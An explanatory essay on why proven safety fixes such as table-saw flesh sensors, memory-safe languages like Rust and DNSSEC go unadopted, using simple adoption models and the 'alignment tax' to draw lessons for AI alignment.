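# Why known technical fixes go unadopted and what this implies for AI alignment

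## What it means for a fix to be known but unused

Some problems persist for years after a working technical fix exists because the people who could use it don't. A *known fix* here is a technique that demonstrably reduces a problem and that people can get if they want it. A known fix can still take more money or effort than it is worth.

Table saws are a small, well-documented case. A table saw has a spinning blade that sticks up through a flat table, and people sometimes cut their fingers while pushing wood into it. The company SawStop makes saws that detect flesh on the blade and stop it quickly enough to leave a shallow cut. Such saws have been on sale in the United States since 2004. *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023), by the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), reports that hospital emergency departments treated about 30,000 blade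 injuries in both 2010 and 2021, with no significant trend in between. About one in ten of the injuries in 2017 was an amputation. The CPSC proposed a rule that would in effect have required this safety feature on new saws, and it expected net benefits of $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion a year. It withdrew the proposal on September 29, 2025, according to the Federal Register (2025), the US government's journal of regulations. The invention was then 26 years old, based on the date in Woodworking Network's *CPSC drops plan to require table saw safety devices*.

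*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) suggests that known methods for making AI systems safe already go unused. According to the paper, existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and better methods will not be enough unless developers also face stronger incentives and accountability.

### Who gets the benefit

The usual starting point is the *externality*, a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one who decides. In an example from *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), someone uses an AI system to make intimate images of a person without consent, and the victim bears a cost that never appears in the developer's accounts. The report adds that companies have less reason to invest in safety when a harm is spread across many people, delayed or hard to trace to its source.

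Externalities invite *free riding*, which means benefiting from other people's effort without contributing. In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1973) gives the example of ship owners who want a lighthouse. The light helps every owner, so each does best if the others pay. The lighthouse may still get built, because a large enough group can split the bill and come out ahead, even while resenting the owners who don't contribute.

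The hockey players in Schelling's title had a different problem. After a stick badly injured Ted Green of the Boston Bruins, most players still didn't wear helmets. One told Newsweek that he didn't wear one "because the other guys don't", and that nobody would mind if the league made them all wear helmets. A teammate of Green's swore he would start wearing one, but Schelling noted that television viewers in Boston knew he hadn't. According to the Taipei Times (2005), players almost always favored a rule requiring helmets when they voted in secret.

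Only some of the players' reasons for going without helmets weaken as more players wear them. Fear of ridicule fades once half the team wears one. This is a *network effect*, meaning that the value of adopting something depends on how many others have adopted it. But a player who thinks a helmet slows him down will want to take it off no matter what his opponents wear. Schelling made roughly this distinction. Sometimes people are stuck at the worse of two stable outcomes and would stay at the better one if they could reach it. In other cases, they need a rule or an enforceable contract to maintain the better outcome.

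A fix also has a *switching cost*, the one-off cost of moving to it from what is in use. Estimates of this cost deserve some suspicion because the people making them may have a stake in the answer, as both sides did in the saw case. The saw makers' trade group told the CPSC that redesign and retooling would cost each manufacturer $2 million to $10 million. SawStop's Stephen Gass, who had petitioned for the rule, put his own firm's tooling at about $200,000 for its first large saw and $700,000 for its first small one.

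### The alignment tax

An *alignment technique* is a method meant to make an AI system act as its developers and users intend. The *alignment tax* is any extra cost of an aligned system over an unaligned one. Jan Leike split this tax into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a post from around the start of 2023, when he worked on alignment at OpenAI.

A *performance tax* is a loss of ability. If the unaligned model scores Z on some capability and the aligned one scores less, the difference is the tax. Leike prefers to measure it by how much more computing the aligned model needs, when it answers, to reach Z. If it must always write two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If it must write four answers on a tenth of its tasks, the tax is 30%, because it writes three extra answers on 10% of the work. (Leike's post gives 40%, which counts the first answer as extra.)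 A *development tax* is the effort and money that go into alignment, such as researchers' time, computing and pay for the people who rate the model's answers. A *time-to-deployment tax* is the delay between having a raw trained model and having one aligned enough to release.

Developers have measured performance taxes above zero on some tests and below zero on others. A *negative alignment tax* means that the technique makes the product better or cheaper.

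Leike thinks a positive tax holds back adoption even for a company with no rivals, since a weaker model is worth less to customers and each day of delay costs sales. Competition makes this worse, and he guesses that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive, particularly for models that customers reach through a programming interface, because those customers can easily change supplier. Adoption is slower when it is hard to switch to the fix, but easy switching between suppliers also discourages it, because a company that adopts the fix alone can lose customers. Leike's example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less use, though he concedes that the products differed in other ways.

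In *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, Ozzie Gooen (2026) objects that this kind of argument usually assumes a company pays the tax on everything its systems do. The company might instead reserve expensive, very safe systems for the fewer than 1% of tasks that carry catastrophic risk. A 1,000% tax on 1% of the computing adds only 10% to the total bill. But someone would have to identify the dangerous tasks beforehand, and a mistake could do serious harm.

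The EA Forum's *alignment tax* entry credits the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with dividing responses into finding ways to pay the tax and ways to reduce it. Technical researchers mostly work on reducing it because they think developers are more likely to implement a technique if it is simple and barely reduces a model's capabilities. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) states this view explicitly.

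### A rule for when a party adopts

These pieces fit into a simple rule. It is this reference's own shorthand and not a result from the literature, though Schelling's diagrams of how payoffs change with the number of adopters are an obvious ancestor. A party adopts a fix when

b(n) + p > c

where b is the benefit to the party itself (as the party sees it), n is the number of others who have adopted, p is the pressure on the party from law, customers and staff, and c is its cost of adopting. Adoption is worthwhile for everyone together when

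b + e > c

where e is the benefit to other people. Pressure is missing from the second line because a fine or a boycott changes the party's incentives without making the fix itself do any more good.

Suppose b = 2, p = 1, c = 5 and e = 20. The party compares b + p = 3 with c = 5 and declines. For everyone together, the comparison is b + e = 22 against 5, so the refusal loses them a net gain of 17. Such refusals add up to the *adoption gap*, the difference between how widely people use a known fix and how widely they would use it if they counted its benefits to everyone. Slightly more than 2 units of extra pressure, or an equal reduction in cost, would change the party's decision. Raising e, even to 20,000, would not change it unless someone turned e into pressure.

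Now let b depend on n, say b(n) = 2 + 0.5n, with p and c as before. With four other adopters the left side is exactly 5, which isn't enough, but with five it rises to 5.5. So a group of six or more can stay at either zero or full adoption with the same costs and pressure, and a temporary push that gets six members to adopt at once can end without adoption falling back. With free riding, b falls as n rises, because one more payer gains nothing once the lighthouse is up.

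The effect of rivalry between companies also depends on n. A developer can bear a tax much more easily when all its competitors bear it too, because it is then less likely to lose customers to them.

Under this rule, adoption can fail because the fix does too little for the party that has to install it, because too few others have it, because the pressure is weak, or because the cost is high. Most of these applied to table saw makers. Their customers suffer the injuries, and table saws probably bring in less than 1% of revenue for the five biggest diversified firms. The industry's voluntary standard added no pressure, because ballots to include the requirement failed in 2015 and 2016. Adoption could also be costly. When Bosch released a saw with its own version of the device, SawStop complained of patent infringement, and in January 2017 a US trade body barred Bosch from importing it. The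 CPSC also expected its rule to cut table saw sales by 17% to 50%.

### Perhaps the fix is not worth it

Any unused fix may be unused because b + e is smaller than c. In that case people are right to leave it alone, and there is no adoption gap, however few people use it. Schelling's paper gives a clear example in smallpox vaccination. The vaccine still worked in 1972, but the United States had not had a confirmed case since 1949, complications from the vaccine were killing six to eight Americans a year, and the Public Health Service had stopped recommending it as routine for children.

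The CPSC's chairman took something like this view of the saw rule. He announced that it would be withdrawn along with several other rules. *CPSC Declares a Regulatory "Turning Point"*, a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, quotes him as objecting to rules that "impose unnecessary costs, restrict consumer choice" or reduce competition.

The agency's own analysis leaves some room for his view. For bench saws, the small portable kind that make up about 79% of sales, its staff put the expected benefit at $3,153 per saw over the saw's life, against a cost of $338 to $1,210. But 69% of the injury costs that the staff counted across all saws were for pain and suffering, which they estimated from jury awards. The staff also had a study of 2017 injuries, in which saws without the newer style of blade guard carried about seven times the risk of saws with it. If that is right, the guards already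 prevent many of the injuries that the flesh-sensing device would be credited with preventing. The staff gave the study limited weight because injuries had not fallen as the new guards spread. That seems reasonable, but the study is still some evidence that the device's benefit is smaller than they estimated.

An externality cannot fully explain why so few table saw buyers chose the device. Pain and suffering fall on the person who gets cut, who in a home workshop is often the buyer. They account for 69% of the $3,153, or about $2,200, which is well above even the high estimate of cost. On the CPSC's numbers, then, many buyers should want the device for their own sake, even with e set to zero, yet evidently too few bought it to affect the injury counts noticeably. The benefit estimate may be too generous, people may underrate their chance of losing a finger, or the shelf price may have put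 them off (the cheapest SawStop cost $900, and the cheapest bench saw $139). The data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

For alignment techniques, e is even harder to estimate, because it depends on how likely and how bad the accidents would be, and informed people disagree widely about both.

### Pressure against inconvenience

AI safety researchers have their own, simpler version of the adoption rule. In October 2021, staff of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, took questions on an online forum. One reader asked them to imagine that it was 2035 and Redwood had built tools that made the best models far less dangerous with hardly any loss of performance. In this scenario, too few of the richest AI companies used the tools, and the world still faced doom. The reader asked what had happened.

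Buck Shlegeris (2021), the organization's chief technology officer, gave the answer in *We're Redwood Research, we do applied alignment research, AMA*. In his model, companies build aligned systems if the pressure on them to use sufficiently reliable alignment techniques is greater than the inconvenience of using them. The pressure can come from a company's leaders, employees, investors, regulators or customers. His model is roughly the rule above, with b included in the pressure and n left out.

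Shlegeris adds a close look at inconvenience, which can be large even when a technique doesn't reduce performance. Suppose an aligned system required writing the training code in Haskell, a programming language much less prone to bugs than Python. Machine learning is not fundamentally harder in Haskell, but all the machine-learning libraries are in Python, so switching would take a great deal of annoying work. Shlegeris expects that a company would be extremely reluctant to do it. (The example involves a network effect, since the libraries are in Python because everyone else uses it.) A technique might also need more components, or skills that the company lacks. He had the impression that machine-learning researchers dislike dealing with human raters and so underuse methods that depend on them. Other techniques might need an independent team that attacks the system to find its flaws, and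 managers who take that team seriously.

Shlegeris then pictures the failure in three ways, according to how much inconvenience there was:

- The companies just didn't care. Pressure was so low that even an easy technique went unused. He would be somewhat surprised by this one, because he thought that people worried about AI risk could persuade basically all the existing companies to do fairly easy things.
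- They cared somewhat, but the technique was too inconvenient. He sees much of the point of applied alignment research as making this less likely, by trying techniques out in miniature and working out the practical kinks before a company needs them.
- The technique was not competitive. Here even a lot of pressure might not be enough, unless it was strong enough to move the whole world at once.

Elsewhere in the thread, he guesses that maybe 30% of the risk from AI accidents comes from situations where researchers had more or less solved the alignment problem in time but the relevant companies did not use the solution. This is one person's guess from 2021, with no model behind it, but if it is even roughly right, non-adoption is a large part of the problem.

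He has since qualified the model. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* points out that pressure often comes from people with different beliefs about what is dangerous, such as regulators, the public or poorly informed staff. A company under such pressure will do whatever satisfies them most cheaply, which may have little to do with what is safest. In the rule, p therefore applies to particular measures, and it may be higher for a technique that outsiders can easily understand and check than for a better one they can't. He still thinks that anyone developing a safety technique should consider whether it will be incredibly inconvenient and expensive.

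The reader who had asked about 2035 then asked Shlegeris about governance and other kinds of coordination, and whether any historical examples informed his beliefs. Shlegeris said it was a great question and that he didn't have a good answer.

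## Memory-safe programming languages

One historical example, from software security, closely resembles Shlegeris's hypothetical in which a company has to move its code to a less bug-prone language. Memory-safe languages, which prevent one of the most damaging kinds of bug, have existed for decades, but much of the software that other software depends on is still written in C and C++, which allow that kind of bug.

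### Memory errors

A running program keeps its data in memory, which works like a long row of numbered boxes. C and C++ let the programmer handle the box numbers directly. The programmer asks for a block of boxes (a *buffer*) and gets the number of the first one. The programmer must then use only the boxes in that block and give the block back exactly once, but neither language enforces these rules.

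Suppose a buffer has room for 16 characters and the program copies a 20-character name into it. The last four characters overwrite whatever comes next in memory, which might be the location of the next instruction to run. An attacker who chooses the name carefully can sometimes take over the program. Reading past the end of a buffer is also dangerous. The Heartbleed bug of 2014 let anyone send an affected web server a short message, overstate its length, and ask for it back. The server returned the message plus up to 64 kilobytes of adjacent memory, which sometimes included passwords.

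The other common error is *use-after-free*. The program gives a block back but keeps the old box number and uses it later. By then another part of the program may have put something else there.

C omits the checks because they slow programs down. Its designers, working on the small computers of the early 1970s, wanted fast programs that could control the hardware directly.

There are two main ways to prevent these errors. The older one, which predates C, is a *garbage collector*, code that runs alongside the program, finds the blocks the program can still reach, and frees the rest. The programmer never frees anything and so can't free it too early. Languages with garbage collectors, such as Java and Python, usually also check that each access to a list falls inside it. The collector and the checks take extra memory and processor time, and sometimes the program pauses while the collector runs.

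Rust, which had its first stable release in 2015, does most of its memory-safety checks before the program runs. Every value has one owner, and the program frees the value's memory automatically when the owner goes out of use. Other code can borrow the value, but the compiler (the tool that turns source code into a runnable program) rejects any program in which a borrower might outlast the owner.

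Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude AI models, illustrates this with a function that fills a new buffer and returns it. In Zig, a newer language that leaves memory management to the programmer as C does, the caller has to remember to free the buffer, and code that doesn't free it still compiles. In Rust, ownership passes to the caller, so the programmer doesn't have to remember to free the buffer. Rust's compiler can't verify some operations, such as accessing hardware directly or calling a C library. Programmers can put these in a block marked `unsafe` and take responsibility for checking them.

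### Why C lasted

For a long time, memory-safe languages didn't suit the programs where memory errors do the most damage. Operating systems and browsers need speed and control of the hardware, and a garbage collector interferes with both. Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, describes Java and Kotlin as complementary to C and C++ in Google's phone operating system, not interchangeable with them. For this kind of software, the fix became practical only as Rust matured, so some of those decades were not an adoption gap.

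Existing code was another obstacle. *The Great Refactor* (2025), a proposal from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that moving even a moderately sized C program to Rust would typically have taken experts several person-years. New features and bug fixes might have had to wait during the move. Anthropic adds that leading such a project was a career risk, since the team could maintain two versions for years and end up with a new one that did only 90% of what the old one did.

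Rust experts were also scarce. IFP cites an outsourcing firm's claim that there are a thousand times as many C++ programmers as Rust programmers, which sounds exaggerated. The shortage perpetuated itself, because programmers tend to learn the language that existing code and colleagues use.

Much of the harm fell on users. IFP assumes that fixing a vulnerability (a bug that an attacker can exploit) costs $3,000, that attackers exploit about 0.5% of vulnerabilities, and that an exploited incident costs $4.8 million on average. The expected damage is then $24,000 per vulnerability, eight times the cost of the repair, and most of it probably falls on people other than the programmers. The mismatch is worst for free, open-source libraries, where a handful of volunteers may maintain code that thousands of businesses use without paying.

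Software makers could also patch bugs as people reported them, add defenses that make bugs harder to exploit, or use *fuzzing*, which means feeding a program many odd inputs to see what breaks. Google describes these as successive generations of defense, each useful but each needing resources indefinitely. None of them required anyone to change language, so they were the easier choice in any given year.

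### What happened at Android

Android's developers began to favor memory-safe languages for new code around 2019. According to Google, memory errors made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities that year and 24% in 2024. Vander Stoep puts the share below 20% in 2025. The usual share across the industry is about 70%.

The number of memory vulnerabilities also fell, to an estimated 36 in 2024, despite a slight rise in 2023, so their share didn't fall only because other kinds of bug became more common. Rust doesn't explain the whole decline, because some of the new code was in Java and Kotlin, and the team was also making its old C and C++ code safer.

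The team had adopted Rust for security and was surprised that it also sped up development. Developers had to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes of similar size. Rust changes also spent about 25% less time in code review and needed about 20% fewer revisions. If these numbers are right, Rust is the software equivalent of a negative alignment tax, at least for new code and once a team has learned the language.

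Vander Stoep compared changes of similar size by overlapping groups of Google developers, which removes some sources of bias, but the choice of language was not random. A C++ change may be more likely to touch an old, tangled part of the system, where any change is risky, and the developers who took up Rust first may have been unusually enthusiastic or skilled. These factors probably explain some of the fourfold difference in rollbacks, but they would have to explain all of it before Rust looked like a burden on developers.

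### Is Rust really a thousand times safer?

Vander Stoep also estimates memory vulnerabilities per line of code. In Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, the team had found one potential memory vulnerability, or 0.2 per million lines. It was a buffer overflow in an image library called CrabbyAVIF, and the team fixed it before public release. Android's historical figure for C and C++ is about 1,000 per million lines. That is a 5,000-fold difference, though Vander Stoep claims only "more than 1000x".

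A single vulnerability is too little data for a precise estimate. If vulnerabilities turn up at random, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number extends up to about 5.6. That would be 1.1 per million lines, still about 900 times fewer than in C and C++.

The comparison also sets new code against old, and people have had less time to find the bugs in the Rust code. If its lines are spread evenly between zero and four years old, and a vulnerability survives for 2.5 years on average before someone finds it, about half of the vulnerabilities would still be hidden. Including them would double the estimate for Rust and leave C and C++ about 450 times worse.

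Other problems are harder to quantify. All the data come from one company, which has skilled engineers and chose which parts of Android to write in Rust. Security researchers may also have searched the C and C++ code much more thoroughly. Even if these problems together inflate the ratio by another factor of ten, Rust is still about 45 times better. The exact figure of a thousand is unreliable, but it seems safe to conclude that the difference is very large.

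The `unsafe` blocks offer a rough check on this. They hold about 4% of Android's Rust code, or 200,000 lines. If those lines were as error-prone as C, they would contain about 200 memory vulnerabilities, but the team had found only one in all 5 million lines of Rust. Vander Stoep suggests that the count is low partly because `unsafe` leaves most of Rust's checks on, and partly because reviewers look at those blocks more closely.

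Memory bugs can also occur in the libraries a program relies on. *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, November 2026) reported that Microsoft's FORGE Lab had used an AI system to find several in the libraries that come with Rust. Much of that library code is `unsafe` behind a safe interface. The programmers who wrote it had sometimes assumed that other code would not stop partway through, that code supplied by users would be correct, or that the underlying system would behave as expected. When such an assumption fails, a program written entirely in safe Rust can corrupt memory.

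The Rust compiler also has bugs that let safe code read freed memory. *What the 11-year-old Rust borrow checker bug means* (Owen, 2026) describes one that surfaced in October 2026. The Rust project says that exploiting it takes deliberately malicious code. Anthropic's researchers published another on December 2, according to *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026). They had asked Claude to prove that safe Rust is safe, and it produced dozens of counterexamples, including a five-line program that reads freed memory.

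Safe Rust does not strictly guarantee memory safety. The compiler bugs matter most to anyone who runs a stranger's Rust code and relies on the compiler to contain it. They reveal little about how often ordinary programmers make mistakes, which is what the Android figures measure. The library bugs are more worrying in that respect, but one fix to a shared library can protect every program later built with the fixed version.

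### Why most old code can stay

Most organizations would never adopt Rust if they had to rewrite all their existing code. Google argues that they can get most of the benefit by using it only for new code, because people gradually find and fix the vulnerabilities in old code.

Suppose that vulnerabilities have a mean lifetime of L years and that their lifetimes follow an exponential distribution. The fraction of a batch that remains after t years is then

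exp(−t/L)

For Android and Chromium, the project behind Google's Chrome browser, L is about 2.5 years. The fraction of vulnerabilities left after five years is exp(−2) = 0.135, so five-year-old code has about 1/7.4 the vulnerability density of new code. Google also cites a 2022 study of open-source software by Alexopoulos and colleagues, in which vulnerabilities lasted longer. With those longer lifetimes, five-year-old code has 1/3.4 the density of new code, which implies that L is about 4.1 years.

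A small extension of the model shows why this matters so much. Let V be the number of vulnerabilities in a program and r the number that programmers add each year. Then

dV/dt = r − V/L

and V settles at rL. The total amount of old code doesn't appear in that result. With r = 100 and L = 2.5, the program settles at 250 vulnerabilities. Now suppose that the team writes nine-tenths of its new code in a safe language, so that r falls to 10. After t years, V is 25 + 225 exp(−t/2.5). That comes to about 55 after five years, a fall of 78%, and nobody has rewritten a line of old code. With L = 4.1 the fall is about 63%.

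Google ran a more realistic simulation, in which the code doubles every six years and the move to safe languages takes ten years. Memory vulnerabilities fell sharply even though unsafe code kept growing. Android followed the same pattern and did somewhat better than the simulation.

This lowers the cost in the adoption rule from that of a huge rewrite to a modest extra amount for each new component. Code in the old and new languages still has to work together in one program, and Google has funded some of the work needed to make that possible, including with a $1 million grant to the Rust Foundation.

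One weakness of the model is that L is an average over only the vulnerabilities that somebody eventually found, so it leaves out any that the old tools could not find. Groß (2026) notes in *Fuzzers vs. AI* that searchers have recently found hundreds and sometimes thousands of new bugs in programs that had already been heavily fuzzed. In Chrome's JavaScript engine, an AI system called BigSleep found 45 vulnerabilities in six months while a fuzzer found 37, and only about a quarter of the bugs overlapped. Old code may therefore contain more vulnerabilities than the formula predicts.

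AI tools also shorten L for anyone who uses them and fixes the bugs they find. Android has people to do that, but a neglected library may not, and its bugs don't disappear just because time passes. The case for leaving old code alone is much weaker for neglected libraries, which are the ones IFP wants to rewrite.

### Pressure from the US government

The US National Security Agency and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) have jointly urged developers to use memory-safe languages. CISA also asked software makers to publish a memory-safety roadmap by January 1, 2026. The software vendor Curtail points out that this guidance is not law, but expects federal purchasing rules to make such guidance compulsory in practice for companies that sell to the government.

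There seems to be no public count of how many companies met the deadline. CISA's separate Secure by Design pledge, launched in 2024, is no better a measure, because it is also voluntary and asks signers to work on reducing at least one class of vulnerability, which need not be memory errors.

CISA's August 2026 review of vulnerabilities provides indirect and fairly discouraging evidence. Zorz (2026), in *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes*, reports that 41.5% of the entries in the agency's catalog of exploited vulnerabilities belong to types that have been on a list of the 25 worst weaknesses nearly every year since 2019. Three of today's ten most common types would have counted as "unforgivable" under the research organization MITRE's 2007 standard. CISA attributes their survival to the culture of software companies, not to unsolved technical problems. Zorz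 adds that too many vendors have been slow to act despite years of urging from the agency.

These numbers cover several kinds of flaw, and Rust would do little about some of them, such as broken access control. The review also can't be used to judge whether the roadmaps worked, because it covers fiscal years 2024 and 2025, which ended before the roadmap deadline. Even a company that switched all its new code to a memory-safe language on the day of the deadline would still have vulnerabilities in its old code for years. But the pressure on companies looks weak, because ignoring the request broke no law and complying with it only meant publishing a plan.

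### AI makes rewriting cheap

The cost of switching has fallen much faster than the pressure to switch has risen. Anthropic says that migrating a million lines of code used to cost $3 million to $4 million in engineering work over four years and now costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars. Anthropic sells the AI that does the work, but several 2026 projects support the general claim.

Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* describes how the company used its Gemini model to help rewrite giflib, a C library for GIF images, in Rust. 何 (2026), in *谷歌Gemini AI助C程式碼移植Rust 意外揪出零日漏洞*, a Taiwanese news report, gives the details. Although the library had only about 3,000 lines, engineers had to correct Gemini's handling of pointers (the box numbers described earlier), especially where the Rust code interacted with other C code. They then decoded more than 30 million real GIFs with both versions and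 checked that the results matched exactly.

Six days of fuzzing found two flaws in the original C library. One was an out-of-bounds write introduced by an earlier patch, so even a mature library can gain new memory errors when it is patched. Outside researchers later publicly reported that out-of-bounds write, but Google had already moved its production systems to the Rust version. The Rust version ran about as fast as the C version. Google could also remove the sandboxes (isolated environments) it had used to contain the C library, which cut the longest delays.

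Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, was a much bigger job. It had 535,496 lines of Zig and kept having use-after-free crashes and memory leaks. Anthropic bought it in December 2025. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) describes moving it to Rust in 11 days, with about 64 copies of Claude working at once at the peak. The AI use would have cost around $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, with no other improvements in the meantime, and says "We never would've done that." The realistic alternative was to keep fixing the same kinds of bug one at a time.

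Bun's full test suite passed before the merge, but the new code still had 19 new bugs, which the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, one kind of check runs in every version of a Zig program, but the compiler removes the Rust equivalent from the released version, along with any useful code inside it. About 4% of the new code is in `unsafe` blocks, and Bun still includes large C and C++ libraries. But one benchmark that used 6,745 megabytes of memory now uses 609, and Bun runs 2% to 5% faster.

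GitHub's port was about as large. *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) reports that the company turned the software behind its Copilot coding assistant into more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about 14.5 weeks, for roughly $120,000 of AI use. One engineer, Stephen Toub, led the work, and teammates reviewed it and built some connecting parts. No human read all of the new code. The team made the change in 128 steps while continuing to release new versions, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). *Making the migration affordable* (Downie, 2026) quotes Toub's estimate that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two. The port's benefit was speed. The old version was in TypeScript, which is already memory-safe, so the port is evidence about cost but not about safety.

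Bun and GitHub each paid around 15 to 20 cents per line of Rust for AI, against $3 to $4 per line for traditional migration. The AI figures leave out the engineers' time, so the comparison somewhat overstates the savings. Smaller projects suggest a similar drop in labor. Willison (2026) quotes the developer who moved part of the Ladybird browser's JavaScript engine to Rust, about 25,000 lines, in two weeks instead of several months. *Translating Large-Scale C Repositories to Idiomatic Rust* (2025) tested an automatic translator, and when its output failed some tests, human developers finished the job in 4.5 hours on average.

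These projects were all unusually easy to automate because the old program specified exactly what the new one should do, and a compiler and tests could check the result without a human judge. Alignment work often lacks such a check, which is a reason for caution about how far AI will cut its cost.

### The case against rewriting curl

Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a C program and library for transferring data over the internet. In the autumn of 2026 he learned that strangers had twice used AI to rewrite it in Rust, and one of them reported spending $8,600. In *Actual curl rewrites in rust*, Stenberg (2026) was amused but not at all persuaded.

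His first objection is that Rust would prevent few of curl's problems. Of the 81 vulnerabilities the project had confirmed so far in 2026, a memory-safe language would most likely have prevented 14, or 17%. That is far below the 70% people usually quote for C and C++. Memory errors do tend to be more severe than other vulnerabilities, as Google notes, so those 14 could account for more than 17% of the danger. Still, applying the 70% figure to a carefully maintained C program is likely to overstate the benefit.

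The second objection is that maintaining a rewrite is harder than producing it. AI agents took a little over three weeks to turn curl's 185,000 lines of C into 340,000 lines of Rust. In that time, curl's own developers fixed more than 200 bugs, including a few vulnerabilities, and the Rust copy had none of those fixes. Anyone who wants people to use the copy will have to keep up with about 11 changes to curl a day, and would need decades to match curl's record of not breaking the programs that depend on it.

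One commenter thought the 17% was a very good reason to rewrite curl, and that a safer language would also let its developers attempt more ambitious changes. Stenberg replied that good architecture, tests and tools already let them do that. He has a stake in the answer, but he would also have to maintain the rewritten code.

Curl is close to the opposite of the libraries IFP has in mind, which have few maintainers and little money. IFP estimates that rewriting 100 million lines of such code would cost about $100 million and save about $2 billion. Replacing IFP's 70% with curl's 17% cuts the saving to about $500 million, which still exceeds the cost, although the other inputs are rough. But the rewrites would save nothing unless people used them, so IFP's budget includes work with maintainers, many of whom don't know Rust, and with the Linux distributors who decide which version of a library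 most users get.

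## Signed domain names (DNSSEC)

The Domain Name System Security Extensions (DNSSEC) let the owner of an internet name sign the records that tell computers where to find it, which makes forged records detectable. This works only if the owner signs the records and someone else checks the signatures, so neither benefits from acting alone. By contrast, a team that writes its new code in Rust gets safer code even if nobody else does. Engineers published the first DNSSEC standard in 1997 and a stable version in 2005, but most domain names are still unsigned.

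### How a forged answer misdirects a user

Computers on the internet have numerical addresses, and the Domain Name System (DNS) is the directory that matches names to them. When someone types www.example.com, the browser asks a *resolver*, a server that usually belongs to the person's internet provider. The resolver starts at the top of the directory, called the root, and gets the addresses of the servers for .com. The .com servers refer it to the servers for example.com, which supply the address of www.example.com. The resolver passes this address to the browser and keeps a copy for a while to answer later requests faster.

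The original design gave the resolver no way to check these answers. If an attacker gets a false reply in ahead of the real one, the resolver accepts it, and the user ends up at the attacker's machine despite having typed the right name. Everyone else who uses that resolver may also get the false address until the stored copy expires. This attack is called *cache poisoning*. APNIC's *Calling time on DNSSEC?* (2024) dates the first report of it to 1990. (APNIC manages internet addresses for the Asia-Pacific region and measures how many people DNSSEC protects.)

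With DNSSEC, the owner of example.com creates a pair of matching keys and signs the domain's records with the private key. Anyone can check the signatures with the public key. An attacker could make a different pair, so the resolver must also check that the public key belongs to example.com. The .com registry, which runs the .com part of the directory, publishes a fingerprint of example.com's public key and signs it with .com's own key. The root does the same for .com. Resolvers that check signatures come with the root's public key, so they can verify .com's key, then example.com's key, and finally the address, a process called *validation*. If a signature is wrong, the resolver returns an error instead of an address.

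An attacker might instead strip out the signatures so that example.com looks like one of the many unsigned names. That fails too, because the signed records at .com show whether example.com should have signatures. A resolver can therefore keep accepting unsigned names without being fooled about signed ones. *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) uses email to show why this matters. Someone who gets an unsigned email from Alice can't tell whether it is forged or Alice just doesn't sign her email, and rejecting all unsigned email would mean losing contact with everyone who hasn't adopted signatures.

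### Why neither side wants to go first

DNSSEC protects a lookup only if the domain's owner has signed the name and the operator of the user's resolver validates the signature. The value of either side's work therefore depends on how widely the other has adopted DNSSEC, but the burdens begin immediately for both. The owner has to maintain keys indefinitely, and the operator takes on extra work and probably some complaints when a badly signed site stops loading.

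In the adoption rule, b(n) starts near zero for both. The root zone was signed in July 2010 and .com in March 2011, but by February 2013 only 0.15% of .com names were signed.

The cost c also depends on n here, which the simple version of the rule leaves out. If an owner makes a mistake when changing keys while few resolvers validate, hardly anyone notices. If the resolvers of 40% of users validate, the same mistake takes the site offline for all of those users. As validation spreads, signing protects more people, but a mistake also cuts off more of them.

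### Ozment and Schechter's model

Ozment and Schechter studied how a security technology gets its first users. In the simple version of their model, x is the share of users who have adopted, B(x) is the benefit to each adopter, and c is the cost. Users can see what others have done and can adopt at any moment, so each waits until B(x) > c. If B(x) starts below c, nobody adopts, even when everyone would gain by adopting together. Adoption continues without help once it passes the *tipping point*, the share at which B(x) = c.

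The location of the tipping point depends heavily on the shape of B. Under Metcalfe's law, a common assumption about networks, each new member adds the same amount of value for everyone else. In a large network that gives roughly

B(x) = Mx

where M is the benefit once everyone has adopted. Ozment and Schechter prefer a curve with diminishing returns, based on work by Odlyzko and Tilly:

B(x) = ln(1 + (e^M − 1)x)

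Setting this equal to c and solving gives the tipping point:

x* = (e^c − 1)/(e^M − 1)

Suppose M = 5 and c = 2. Under Metcalfe's law the tipping point is 2/5, or 40% of users. Under the other curve it is 6.39/147.4, or about 4%. A government that required its own agencies and contractors to adopt might reach 4%, but 40% would be much harder. If M is smaller than c, x* is greater than 1, so there is no tipping point and the adoption gained from a temporary push won't last, however large the push is. The paper doesn't estimate M or c for DNSSEC, so it can't show which of these situations applies.

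The paper describes six ways to get past the tipping point, and considers how each might work for DNSSEC:

- Make everyone adopt. No government could do this for the whole internet.
- Make some people adopt, enough to reach the tipping point. The US government was considering this for its own agencies, and bank regulators could do it for banks.
- Bundle the technology with something that early adopters want. One proposal was a signed record telling browsers to connect to a site only over a secure connection.
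- Make it useful inside a single organization. Companies bought their first fax machines to connect their own offices, and SSH, a tool for controlling computers remotely, spread in much the same way.
- Get likely early adopters to move together, for example through a consortium of financial firms.
- Subsidize it. The US Department of Homeland Security was already paying for free DNSSEC software.

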